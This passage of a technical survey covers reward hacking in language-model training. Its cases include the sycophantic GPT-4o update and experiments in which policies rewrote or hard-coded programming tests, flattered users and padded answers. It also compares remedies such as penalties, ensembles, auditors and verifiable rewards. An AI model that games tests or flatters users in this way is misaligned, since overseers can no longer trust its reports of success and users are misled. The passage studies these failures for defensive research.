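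The time limit certainly affected how many errors raters made. Reading a 5,000-token passage at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, so nobody could have read one in the three minutes allowed. Expert raters with enough time would presumably have made fewer errors. But raters earned $1.50 for a wrong judgement and $3 for a correct one, so at the same rates per minute, a 15-minute judgement would cost $7.50 to $15. The "true" answers were also ratings, but more expensive ones, from three to five people per question working without time limits. A developer who buys quick judgements of difficult outputs saves money but gets a reward that is easier to hack.

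### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from users cost a developer almost nothing, but OpenAI has described what can go wrong with them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

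In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make GPT-4o more sycophantic. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

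Thumbs-up data are very different from expert ratings. Users choose whether to click, they react to a single response in their own conversation, and nobody trains them or checks their knowledge. They are also the people being flattered, unlike the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' test. OpenAI must have used something to predict the clicks, since no user sees the responses that a policy writes during reinforcement learning, but it has not said whether this was a separate reward model.

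The tests before release fit the pattern of mistaken ratings. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. The reward and the user test both relied on approval, so the test couldn't reveal the problem. The experts' impressions were the better guide, though OpenAI had no numbers to set against the user data.

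This case is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI, which runs one of the world's most used AI products, attributed the failure partly to a reward based on users' approval. But it called its explanation an early assessment, published no measurements, and had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the case doesn't establish how much of the failure that reward caused.

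### What people preferred, and what companies publish

But there is also a lot of evidence that people like what RLHF produces. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred even a small InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, and found that InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy's summaries to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They gave full marks to 45% of the larger RLHF policy's summaries, about twice the rate for the human-written ones.

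Raters may have approved of summaries that fooled them, but that is unlikely for short summaries, which they can check against the post. The researchers also judged some of the summaries themselves, and agreed with the raters 77% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that its researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this by training raters, answering their questions in a shared chat room and dismissing the weakest. Raters spent thousands of hours on the training set. Careful supervision can evidently reduce faults in ratings, at least where the researchers can judge the outputs themselves.

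Products trained this way are also very popular. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. So many people would be unlikely to keep using a product that reward hacking had made useless. But popularity, like ratings, measures approval, and the reward model is only one of many things that make a chatbot useful.

Nobody outside the companies can work out how often training on learned rewards goes wrong. A developer that notices reward hacking during training and restarts the run has no obligation to tell anyone, and it rarely has a reason to publish details of a successful run. The public record therefore lacks both the number of failures and the number of attempts. Even for the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the release in advance and that its release notes contained too little information about the changes.

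Published incidents are probably not typical failures, and they may under-represent the faults that matter most for expert subjects. Millions of users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, but they would have much more trouble noticing a plausible argument for a wrong answer. Developers would have the same trouble. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled by their own models.

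Outsiders also depend on companies to explain the causes, since only the company knows which rewards it used. Some companies share inconvenient findings. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, could test Claude 2's reward model only because the company gave them access. Academic teams without such access have to experiment on small open models. This is why the most carefully measured results come from policies with about 7 billion parameters, while no measurements are available for the largest deployed failure.

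## Trials of ways to make a reward model safer to optimise

A developer who keeps the reward model can limit how far the policy moves, combine several reward models, correct the scores with new ratings, or change how the reward model computes them. These methods help mainly when the reward model predicts ratings badly, not when the raters are mistaken.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty and early stopping had much the same effect on gold scores in the OpenAI team's experiments. With either method, developers still need people to judge the current policy's outputs to decide how far to optimise, because the reward model's score keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

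If raters would prefer the earlier of two versions 55% of the time, each check needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. Those comparisons would cost about $520 at 67 cents each, or $12,300 at the value *JudgmentBench* put on its lawyers' time. Ten such checks during a run would cost $5,200 or $123,000. If raters would prefer the earlier version only 52.5% of the time, each check would need four times as many comparisons.

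#### A penalty that grows faster for rare outputs

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalising the square root of the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence, because chi-squared gives more weight to rare outputs. For an output that has become ten times as probable, the KL term is 2.3 and the chi-squared term is 9. For one that has become a thousand times as probable, the terms are 6.9 and 999. Some nonsense that incurs a tolerable penalty under KL would therefore incur a very large one under their proposal.

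The earlier three-output example, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and scores of 0, 2 and 1.5, shows the difference. With a KL penalty, the best possible choice of λ yields an average true reward of about 1.62. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory sets the strength of the new penalty at

λ = σ · √(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores under the reference policy and r is their correlation with the true reward. Here that gives 0.69. The resulting policy never writes the worst output, writes the middle one 59% of the time and earns 1.82. A much weaker penalty would still let it slide towards the middle output.

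In the language-model test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The table gives the median gold score over five runs.

| Training | Gold score | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than the choice of penalty. The chi-squared penalty scored 0.13 points higher than KL, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, although its results were more consistent. The table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the highest gold score, which a developer without a gold model couldn't identify. The theoretical formula has the same problem, because estimating r also requires some measure of the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the chi-squared penalty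 worked well over a wider range of strengths, so a rough estimate may be enough. They didn't compare these results with a policy trained on the gold reward because, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack the gold model too.

The gains were larger for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the reference policy earned a true reward of −72,600, and the ordinary KL penalty left it at −73,400. A chi-squared penalty on visit counts raised it to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. But a KL penalty on visit counts reached −48,900, so most of the improvement came from comparing the states the policies visited. A chatbot that writes one answer per prompt would gain nothing from comparing states. The chi-squared penalty needs almost no extra computing for such a chatbot, but for agents it needs another network, trained alongside the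 policy to tell its behaviour from the reference policy's.

### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models trained on the same ratings with different random seeds often give similar scores to ordinary outputs but different scores to strange ones. An ensemble uses these differences as a sign that the scores may be unreliable. Every model in the ensemble scores each output, and the policy trains on a combination of the scores.

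Suppose three reward models score three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Exploits one model | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploits all three | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Of the first two answers, the exploit has the higher mean because one very high score outweighs two low ones, but the sound answer has the higher minimum. The third answer has the highest mean and the highest minimum of the three. When the minimum is used, a good answer loses whenever a single member underrates it. The developer also has to put the members' scores on a common zero point before taking a minimum.

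Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, using a gold model to score the results. One rule for combining the five rewards took the minimum, and another subtracted a multiple of their variance from their mean. They reported that both rules practically eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-n sampling and improved performance by up to 70%. Under PPO, the rules always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. The results held when the team reversed a quarter of the preference labels at random.

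Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They also found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that the benefit was greater when the members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. But some reward hacking survived even then, because all the members made similar mistakes. For example, policies trained on ensembles learned to answer requests for help with lists much more often.

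The two studies are compatible. Random label noise affects each member somewhat differently, so an ensemble can detect its effects. But a consistent bias in the ratings, such as a mild preference for lists or length, shifts every member's scores in the same direction. A gold model may share that bias, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it by examining the policies' outputs.

An ensemble needs no new ratings. Four extra members as large as the policy add about 40% to the arithmetic in a PPO round, and if each has 7 billion parameters, they need another 56 GB of memory. Members with different pretraining must each be pretrained separately, which takes about 125 petaflop/s-days for a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. That is roughly a thousand times the estimate given earlier for training InstructGPT's reward model on its ratings.

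### New ratings of what the policy now writes

Optimisation makes an exploit easier to find because the policy produces it more often. In the earlier example, training with λ = 0.5 raised the frequency of a bad output from one in a million to 2.2%, so a sample of 200 outputs from the trained policy would have a 99% chance of containing it. Comparing 200 new outputs with alternatives would cost $134 at 67 cents each, or about $3,200 at the *JudgmentBench* value. Meta took a similar approach when it repeatedly collected new data for Llama 2, as did the Atari experiments in which fresh comparisons removed exploits.

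*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (October 2025) turns the idea into a procedure for a reward function that a person has written by hand:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect comparisons between that policy's behaviour and the behaviour of a reference policy.
3. Train a network to predict a correction, which the procedure adds to the original reward.
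4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

The training loss in step 3 favours small, downward corrections. Suppose the current reward gives the policy's behaviour 5 points and the reference policy's 3, but the rater prefers the reference policy's. Either raising the 3 or lowering the 5 could fit the rating. The loss is designed to lower the 5 and leave the 3 alone, on the assumption that the original reward scored the exploit too highly. Where the original reward already agrees with the rater, the loss discourages any change. When the team used the ordinary loss instead, the corrected reward overrated mediocre actions by the reference policy, and performance became worse and less stable.

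The team tested the method on simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment, and on a small grid world. A program that knew the true reward supplied the comparisons, with some random noise. The method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four environments. After only two corrections it was clearly ahead in three, and in traffic it tied with the ordinary method. It also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy, so it doesn't need a good policy to start with.

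Some reward hacking remained. When the team trained new policies on the corrected rewards for longer than it had during the repair, performance held up in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task. The developer would have needed another round of ratings to catch this.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about language models. A hand-written reward may be wrong in one or two places, whereas a learned reward has errors spread throughout. The simulated raters also knew what was good for the patient, which human raters might not. The team said it simulated the raters partly because expert raters are expensive.

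### Changes to the reward model itself

Three proposals from 2026 change the reward model or add something to it. This section focuses mostly on the two whose teams trained policies against the result, because that is stronger evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs.

#### Scores built from a few non-negative factors

The last layer of an ordinary reward model can give a large positive or negative weight to any feature, such as length, that happened to correlate with raters' choices. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) replaces that layer.

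The language model converts each answer into about a thousand non-negative factors. The score is the sum of these factors, each multiplied by a non-negative weight. During training, the model draws factors and weights from probability distributions instead of using fixed values, so it can represent uncertainty. An extra loss term pulls these distributions towards a prior that favours small values. In practice, only a few factors are active for a given answer, and many weights fall close to zero. The hope is that a factor for mere length will be among those that disappear.

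This made better use of ratings. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 comparisons predicted 74.2% of unseen choices, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model. The ordinary model reached only 72.1% with 400,000 comparisons, and the extra 360,000 would cost about $240,000 at 67 cents each. However, Raychev and colleagues found that higher accuracy doesn't always make a reward model safer to optimise.

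The evidence on known biases is mixed. Duan and colleagues tested a new reward model on hard pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but the new model still gave the worse answer the higher score in about 64% of the pairs, barely fewer than the ordinary model's 66%.

Duan and colleagues also report that, in a best-of-n test with a gold model, the ordinary reward model was overoptimised as divergence grew, while the new one stayed in line with the gold score. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points over the starting policies, but the individual results in the paper average to gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the larger gain came from two question-answering tests.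 For the other policy, four of the five rival reward models produced a higher average than the new one.

Only one small test used human judges. Two experts with PhD backgrounds compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy before and after training. One preferred the trained policy's answer 26 times and the original's 21 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The other preferred the trained policy's answer 25 times and the original's 10 times. The test shows some improvement from training, but it can't show that the new design reduced reward hacking, because it didn't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

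Training time rose only slightly, from 3.88 to 4.18 hours for a 2-billion-parameter reward model and from 11.70 to 11.86 hours for one with 8 billion.

#### A second network that audits the score

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train another network to detect when a policy is exploiting it (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*).

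In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker is trained to get high scores from the reward model while avoiding detection. A small network called the Auditor uses the reward model's internal features for each answer to estimate the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The Auditor is trained on good examples, which raters preferred and which also pass a task-specific check, and on bad examples produced by the Hacker. These bad examples score well above the preferred answer, and their features differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. The two networks are trained in turns, so the Auditor's training includes new exploits as they emerge.

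In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on

gated score = score × A^γ,

where A is the Auditor's probability and γ is usually 2. In one test with high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With those values, a genuine answer that scores 4 keeps 3.2 points, while an exploit with the same score keeps 0.2. The formula needs positive scores. If an exploit scored −3, multiplying by a small number would raise its score almost to zero. A developer therefore has to choose the zero point with care.

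The tests covered three known kinds of reward hacking: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, writing too much, and gaming programming tests by hard-coding outputs or altering the tests. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy also allow a direct comparison with other remedies:

| Training | Gave in to the user | Average length (tokens) | Gamed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
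| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO without a remedy | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The KL penalty reduced hacking but also lost some of the benefit of training. Helpfulness in the first task fell from 79.2 to 70.1 with the penalty, compared with 78.6 with the Auditor. With the ensemble, about two-fifths of programs still gamed the tests, which supports Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion. Retraining the reward model on the exploits worked better, but Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually get around a one-time fix.

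Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The Auditor also protected less well against unfamiliar exploits. In a separate experiment, ordinary PPO led to gaming in 61.3% of cases. An Auditor trained on programming reduced this to 19.6%, but one trained only on sycophancy reduced it only to 48.2%. A developer would have to anticipate which kinds of hacking matter, which is not possible for the most worrying kinds because nobody has thought of them yet.

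Beigi and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which programs gamed the tests and GPT-4o to judge overall quality, so no people judged the outputs. They acknowledge that the method may not correct faults in the ratings themselves. The method needs no new ratings if the developer already has suitable checks, but it took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, that would cost about $860 to $1,730, which is less than one human check of the stopping point with lawyers as raters.

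#### Editing the last layer

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) correct the reward model using far fewer resources. They collect pairs in which the model prefers a flawed answer to a good one, average the differences between its internal features for the two answers, and remove the resulting direction from the last layer's weights.

Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, accuracy and polish, with weights of 2 and 1. A good answer with features (3, 1) scores 7, and a flawed one with features (2, 4) scores 8. Subtracting the good answer's features from the flawed one's gives the direction (−1, 3). Removing that direction fully, a setting of 1, changes the weights to 2.1 and 0.7, and both answers then score 7. Removing 1.25 times as much changes the weights to 2.125 and 0.625, so the good answer scores 7 and the flawed one 6.75. Full removal only produces a tie on the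 average of such pairs, which explains why the best setting was above 1 for all eight reward models in the study.

Two attorneys helped write the examples, which cover faults such as invented legal authority and missing caveats. The team had about 20 examples of each fault for the edit. On the targeted faults, the reward models ranked 46% to 75% of test pairs correctly before the edit and 79% to 92% after it. Accuracy on other faults fell slightly in three of the eight models. The test pairs were fixed and had known faults, so the results show better ranking but not safer optimisation. The edit removes three or four directions out of hundreds or thousands, and a policy under training might find others.

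### The remedies compared

| Remedy and mechanism | Test | Hacking that remained | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping: limit drift | Gold model: 16.81 with the penalty, 9.16 without | 43.7% of programs gamed the tests | Repeated human checks to choose the limit |
| Chi-squared penalty: charge more for rare outputs | Gold model: 16.94 | No fall in gold score at the best setting, which required the gold model to find | The same checks, and an extra network for agents |
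| Ensemble: combine several scores | Gold model: best-of-n up to 70% better | Errors that all members share | About 40% more arithmetic with five large members |
| Repair: correct the reward with new comparisons | Simulated raters: best or joint best in four environments | Insulin policy worsened with longer training | New ratings in every round |
| Non-negative factors: drop misleading features | Gold model, benchmarks and two experts on 50 pairs | 64% of hard pairs still ranked wrongly | 1% to 8% more training time |
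| Auditor: reduce suspicious scores | Known biases: gaming cut from 56.9% to 18.4% | Gaming still well above the initial 3.8% | About 580 GPU-hours |
| Edited last layer: remove misleading directions | Known faults in fixed pairs: 79% to 92% ranked correctly | 8% to 21% of targeted pairs still ranked wrongly | Expert-written examples of each fault |

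## Comparisons with pipelines that drop the ratings or the reward model

All of these remedies keep both the ratings and the reward model. Developers have also tried leaving out each part, which should reduce the cost or the hacking if that part causes it.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) drops the separate reward model but keeps the comparisons. It takes the exact solution to the usual training objective and solves it for the score:

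r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

Any policy therefore implies a set of scores for which it is optimal. Z(x) would be very hard to compute, but it is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison, and the loss becomes

−log sigmoid(λ log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − λ log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser))).

This is the reward model's loss, with scores computed from the policy's probabilities. With λ = 0.1, a policy that has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's has a score gap of 0.14 points and a loss of 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start.

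Training lowers this loss over a fixed set of comparisons without sampling outputs from the policy. By the earlier accounting, a 7-billion-parameter policy and its frozen reference copy need 126 GB of memory, half of what PPO needs. Most of that saving comes from dropping the value network. The ratings cost the same as they do with PPO.

Overoptimisation also remains, even though there is no separate score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of λ. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

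Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. At the settings that allowed the most drift, it peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, before the policy had seen any comparison twice, so repetition can't explain the decline. The smallest model drifted furthest and got worse almost immediately, while the largest was less affected. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods.

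The OpenAI team's formula for reinforcement learning is d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. It fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. A quadratic in d, the form of the team's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment therefore supports a rise and fall in win rates but doesn't favour either formula.

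#### Where the missing probability goes

DPO's loss depends only on how the winner's probability has changed relative to the loser's. Suppose training halves the winner's probability and cuts the loser's to an eighth of its old value. The ratio of winner to loser has risen fourfold, as in the earlier example, so the loss is again 0.63. But both outputs are now less likely, and the lost probability has gone to outputs that nobody rated.

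Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy problem with a single comparison, where all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. In the language models, too, the preferred summaries became less probable during training. Performance improved at first as their probability fell and declined only later, so falling probabilities aren't harmful in themselves.

A reward model gives such outputs a score, and a developer who samples them during reinforcement learning can send them to raters. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't sample outputs during training, so the developer has no such chance to check them. Its training statistics also give little indication of when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied scores on comparisons had almost no correlation with the win rate. A developer using DPO therefore still has to pay for independent judgements to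 decide when to stop training.

The experiment doesn't show whether DPO is more or less prone to overoptimisation than RLHF with a separate reward model, because the team didn't run PPO under the same conditions. GPT-4 was also the only judge.

### Replacing the raters with a language model

AI feedback replaces the human raters with a language model that chooses the better of two outputs. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a comparison cost $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a person.

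The first figure uses GPT-4's prices at the time and covers two calls per pair, with the outputs in reverse order in the second call because models tend to favour an output for its position. Each call has about 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. The second figure applies the list price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about 11 cents per 50 words, to 304 words of reading. It appears to be the source of the 67 cents that Raghavendra and colleagues cite, in which case that number is an estimate rather than a price anyone paid.

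Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the costs of training raters, paying experts' higher rates and setting up AI labelling. Both prices are also several years old. At the stated AI price, 50,000 comparisons would cost $3,000. *JudgmentBench*'s value for a lawyer's comparison is about 260 times the price of an AI label. AI feedback would therefore save the most money where experts are expensive, provided it can replace their judgement.

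AI feedback seems to work well in place of human ratings for ordinary tasks that don't require professional knowledge. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI feedback to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human ratings. Some of this gain came from length, and adjusting for it lowered the figures to 59% and 61%. For helpful dialogue, evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy to the baseline 63% of the time and the human-ratings policy 64% of the time. In a test of harmlessness, they judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-ratings policy.

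The evaluation may also have hidden a small amount of reward hacking. Policies trained on either kind of feedback often ended their summaries with extra full stops or spaces, and the researchers removed these before showing the summaries to people.

#### Doing without the reward model as well

Christiano and colleagues needed a reward model because people couldn't judge every output during training, but a language model can. In a variant that Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the language model rates each new output from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Scoring InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes this way would cost about $7,700, even at 3 cents a score.

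Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those from a policy whose reward model had learned from a language model of the same size 60% of the time. The rating model isn't tied to an early policy's outputs, so it doesn't go out of date as a reward model does. But it is still a learned model, and training can exploit its errors.

#### Where AI labels are wrong

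In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had people check the labels that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave to 500 response pairs from each main category of prompt. In a second method, the language model first compared each response's final answer with a known correct one.

| Prompts | Accuracy of plain AI labels | Accuracy with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
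| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Other tasks | 56.6% | 56.6% |

On multiple-choice questions, plain AI labels were no better than chance. The labelling model favoured detailed and well-styled responses over correct ones. After the policy was trained on these labels, people preferred its responses more often in comparisons, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points. With the second method, that share rose by 2.1 points. The result with plain labels resembles the pattern Wen and colleagues found, in which approval rose but correctness did not. However, the test had only 240 prompts, so if each received one response, the changes amount to 11 and 5 responses.

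Labelling all nine responses to a prompt with AI cost ¥0.32, or ¥0.35 with the known answers. Li and colleagues put the human cost at ¥6.3 per pair, with three raters, and at about ¥150 per prompt, although the 36 pairs from nine responses would cost ¥227 at the per-pair rate. AI labels were hundreds of times cheaper by either figure, but the method that corrected them relied on known answers, which someone had to supply.

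Newer models are much better judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders at deciding whether responses in medicine and science met specific criteria. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Human graders match each other about as well on two published benchmarks. This is encouraging for narrow yes-or-no questions, but experts who rate outputs for a reward model usually have the harder task of deciding which whole answer is better.

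### Rewards from checks

For problems with a known answer, a developer can drop both the ratings and the reward model. DeepSeek did this when it trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used rules to reward correct final answers to mathematics problems, programs that passed test cases, and responses in the required format. Rewards of this kind are usually called verifiable.

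DeepSeek avoided neural reward models in reasoning tasks because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and because retraining them would have taken substantial computing and complicated the pipeline. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, or about 5.3 million outputs, roughly 20 times as many as in an InstructGPT run. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

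DeepSeek puts the computing for this run at 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at $2 an hour, excluding the earlier training of the base model. The algorithm, GRPO, also needs no value network. It samples 16 outputs per question and compares each output's reward with the group's average. The run needed no human ratings of outputs, but people had to supply the problems and their answers. If each one cost $100, as Zhu and Kang assume, the problems could cost far more than the computing, but competition problems often come with answers or tests.

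#### Policies that rewrite the tests

A check can also be a poor proxy. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and the test is in another. It can edit both files, so it can pass by making the test always succeed or by changing the target. Because the researchers know the original problem, they can measure the true reward exactly.

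Two of the eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat, and one of them, with 3 billion parameters, ended up cheating on 61% of problems. The team also tried fine-tuning models on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. With this added step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not learned to cheat before ended up cheating on 96% of problems, while a Llama model of similar size still hardly cheated.

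In the Qwen model, every remedy brought cheating below 20%, but some did a lot of damage. A strict instruction not to alter the tests reduced the share of problems solved honestly to zero. Penalties worked better. An honest solution scored 1 point, a dishonest pass scored 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 depending on the penalty, and a failure scored 0. Although cheating still scored higher than failing, it declined and honest performance kept improving. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the penalties cut the share of passing solutions that gamed the visible tests from 38% to 15%.

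Removing the dishonest examples before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems. Removal needs a reliable check of the true answer once for each example, while the penalty needs a detector throughout training. Detection is easy here because every cheat involves a file edit that a simple comparison reveals. It would be much harder if a program passed weak tests without touching them, as happened when Wen and colleagues based the reward on only the two simplest tests.

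In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the tests for medium and hard programming problems. At first, the models wrote new tests that their own programs failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, rarely succeeded, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with simple print statements. One of the two models kept solving easier problems honestly. Training on problems far beyond a model's ability may therefore encourage cheating, because honest attempts receive so little reward.

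The table compares remedies that penalised suspected cheating during training. Wu and Tang restored access to the tests when measuring cheating but removed it when measuring how many problems the models solved.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheated | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheated | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could rewrite tests, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
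| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty based on the policy's internal features | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Could not rewrite tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Denying access to the tests was better than either penalty on every measure. Wu and Tang agree that this is generally the simpler solution. They granted access to study the behaviour, so their rates don't indicate how often deployed systems cheat. The result does illustrate an advantage of checks over reward models. A developer can close a known loophole in a check by changing a file permission, but no comparable fix exists for errors spread throughout a learned score.

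### What DeepSeek still used reward models for

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, and rule-based rewards for mathematics and programming couldn't train it to be helpful in general. For R1, the full model, DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and added two learned reward models for other requests.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the company, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and kept preferred and rejected responses comparable in length to guard against the bias that Singhal and colleagues measured. It trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness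 model scored only the final summary.

In its last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an example in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. This is evidence that overoptimisation also occurs outside small experiments, though the paper gives no human judgements of the responses.

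R1 kept the reward model but replaced human comparisons of helpfulness with AI feedback. This was one company's practice in early 2025, and a developer with different products might well choose differently.

### Having experts write criteria

Rubrics are an alternative for subjects without a single correct answer. An expert writes a list of criteria for each prompt and gives each a weight. During training, a language model decides which criteria an output meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the combined weight of all the criteria. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose and 2 for saying when to seek urgent care. An answer that omits only the dose earns 0.7.

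The expert's work then depends on the number of prompts, not the number of outputs. A rubric also remains usable when the policy changes, so the developer needn't buy new comparisons for every round, although new kinds of bad answer may require new criteria. If a physician took 30 minutes per rubric, rubrics for 12,500 medical prompts would cost $150,000 at $24 an hour or $1.25 million at $200. At the $2.16 per item that Lyu and colleagues paid, the total would be about $27,000. Developers must also pay to grade every output during training, which gives them a reason to use a cheap model as the grader.

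Mahmoud and colleagues tested how the choice of grader affects training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with existing rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. They then counted how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training grader were rejected by all three models in a stronger reference panel.

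| Grader | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

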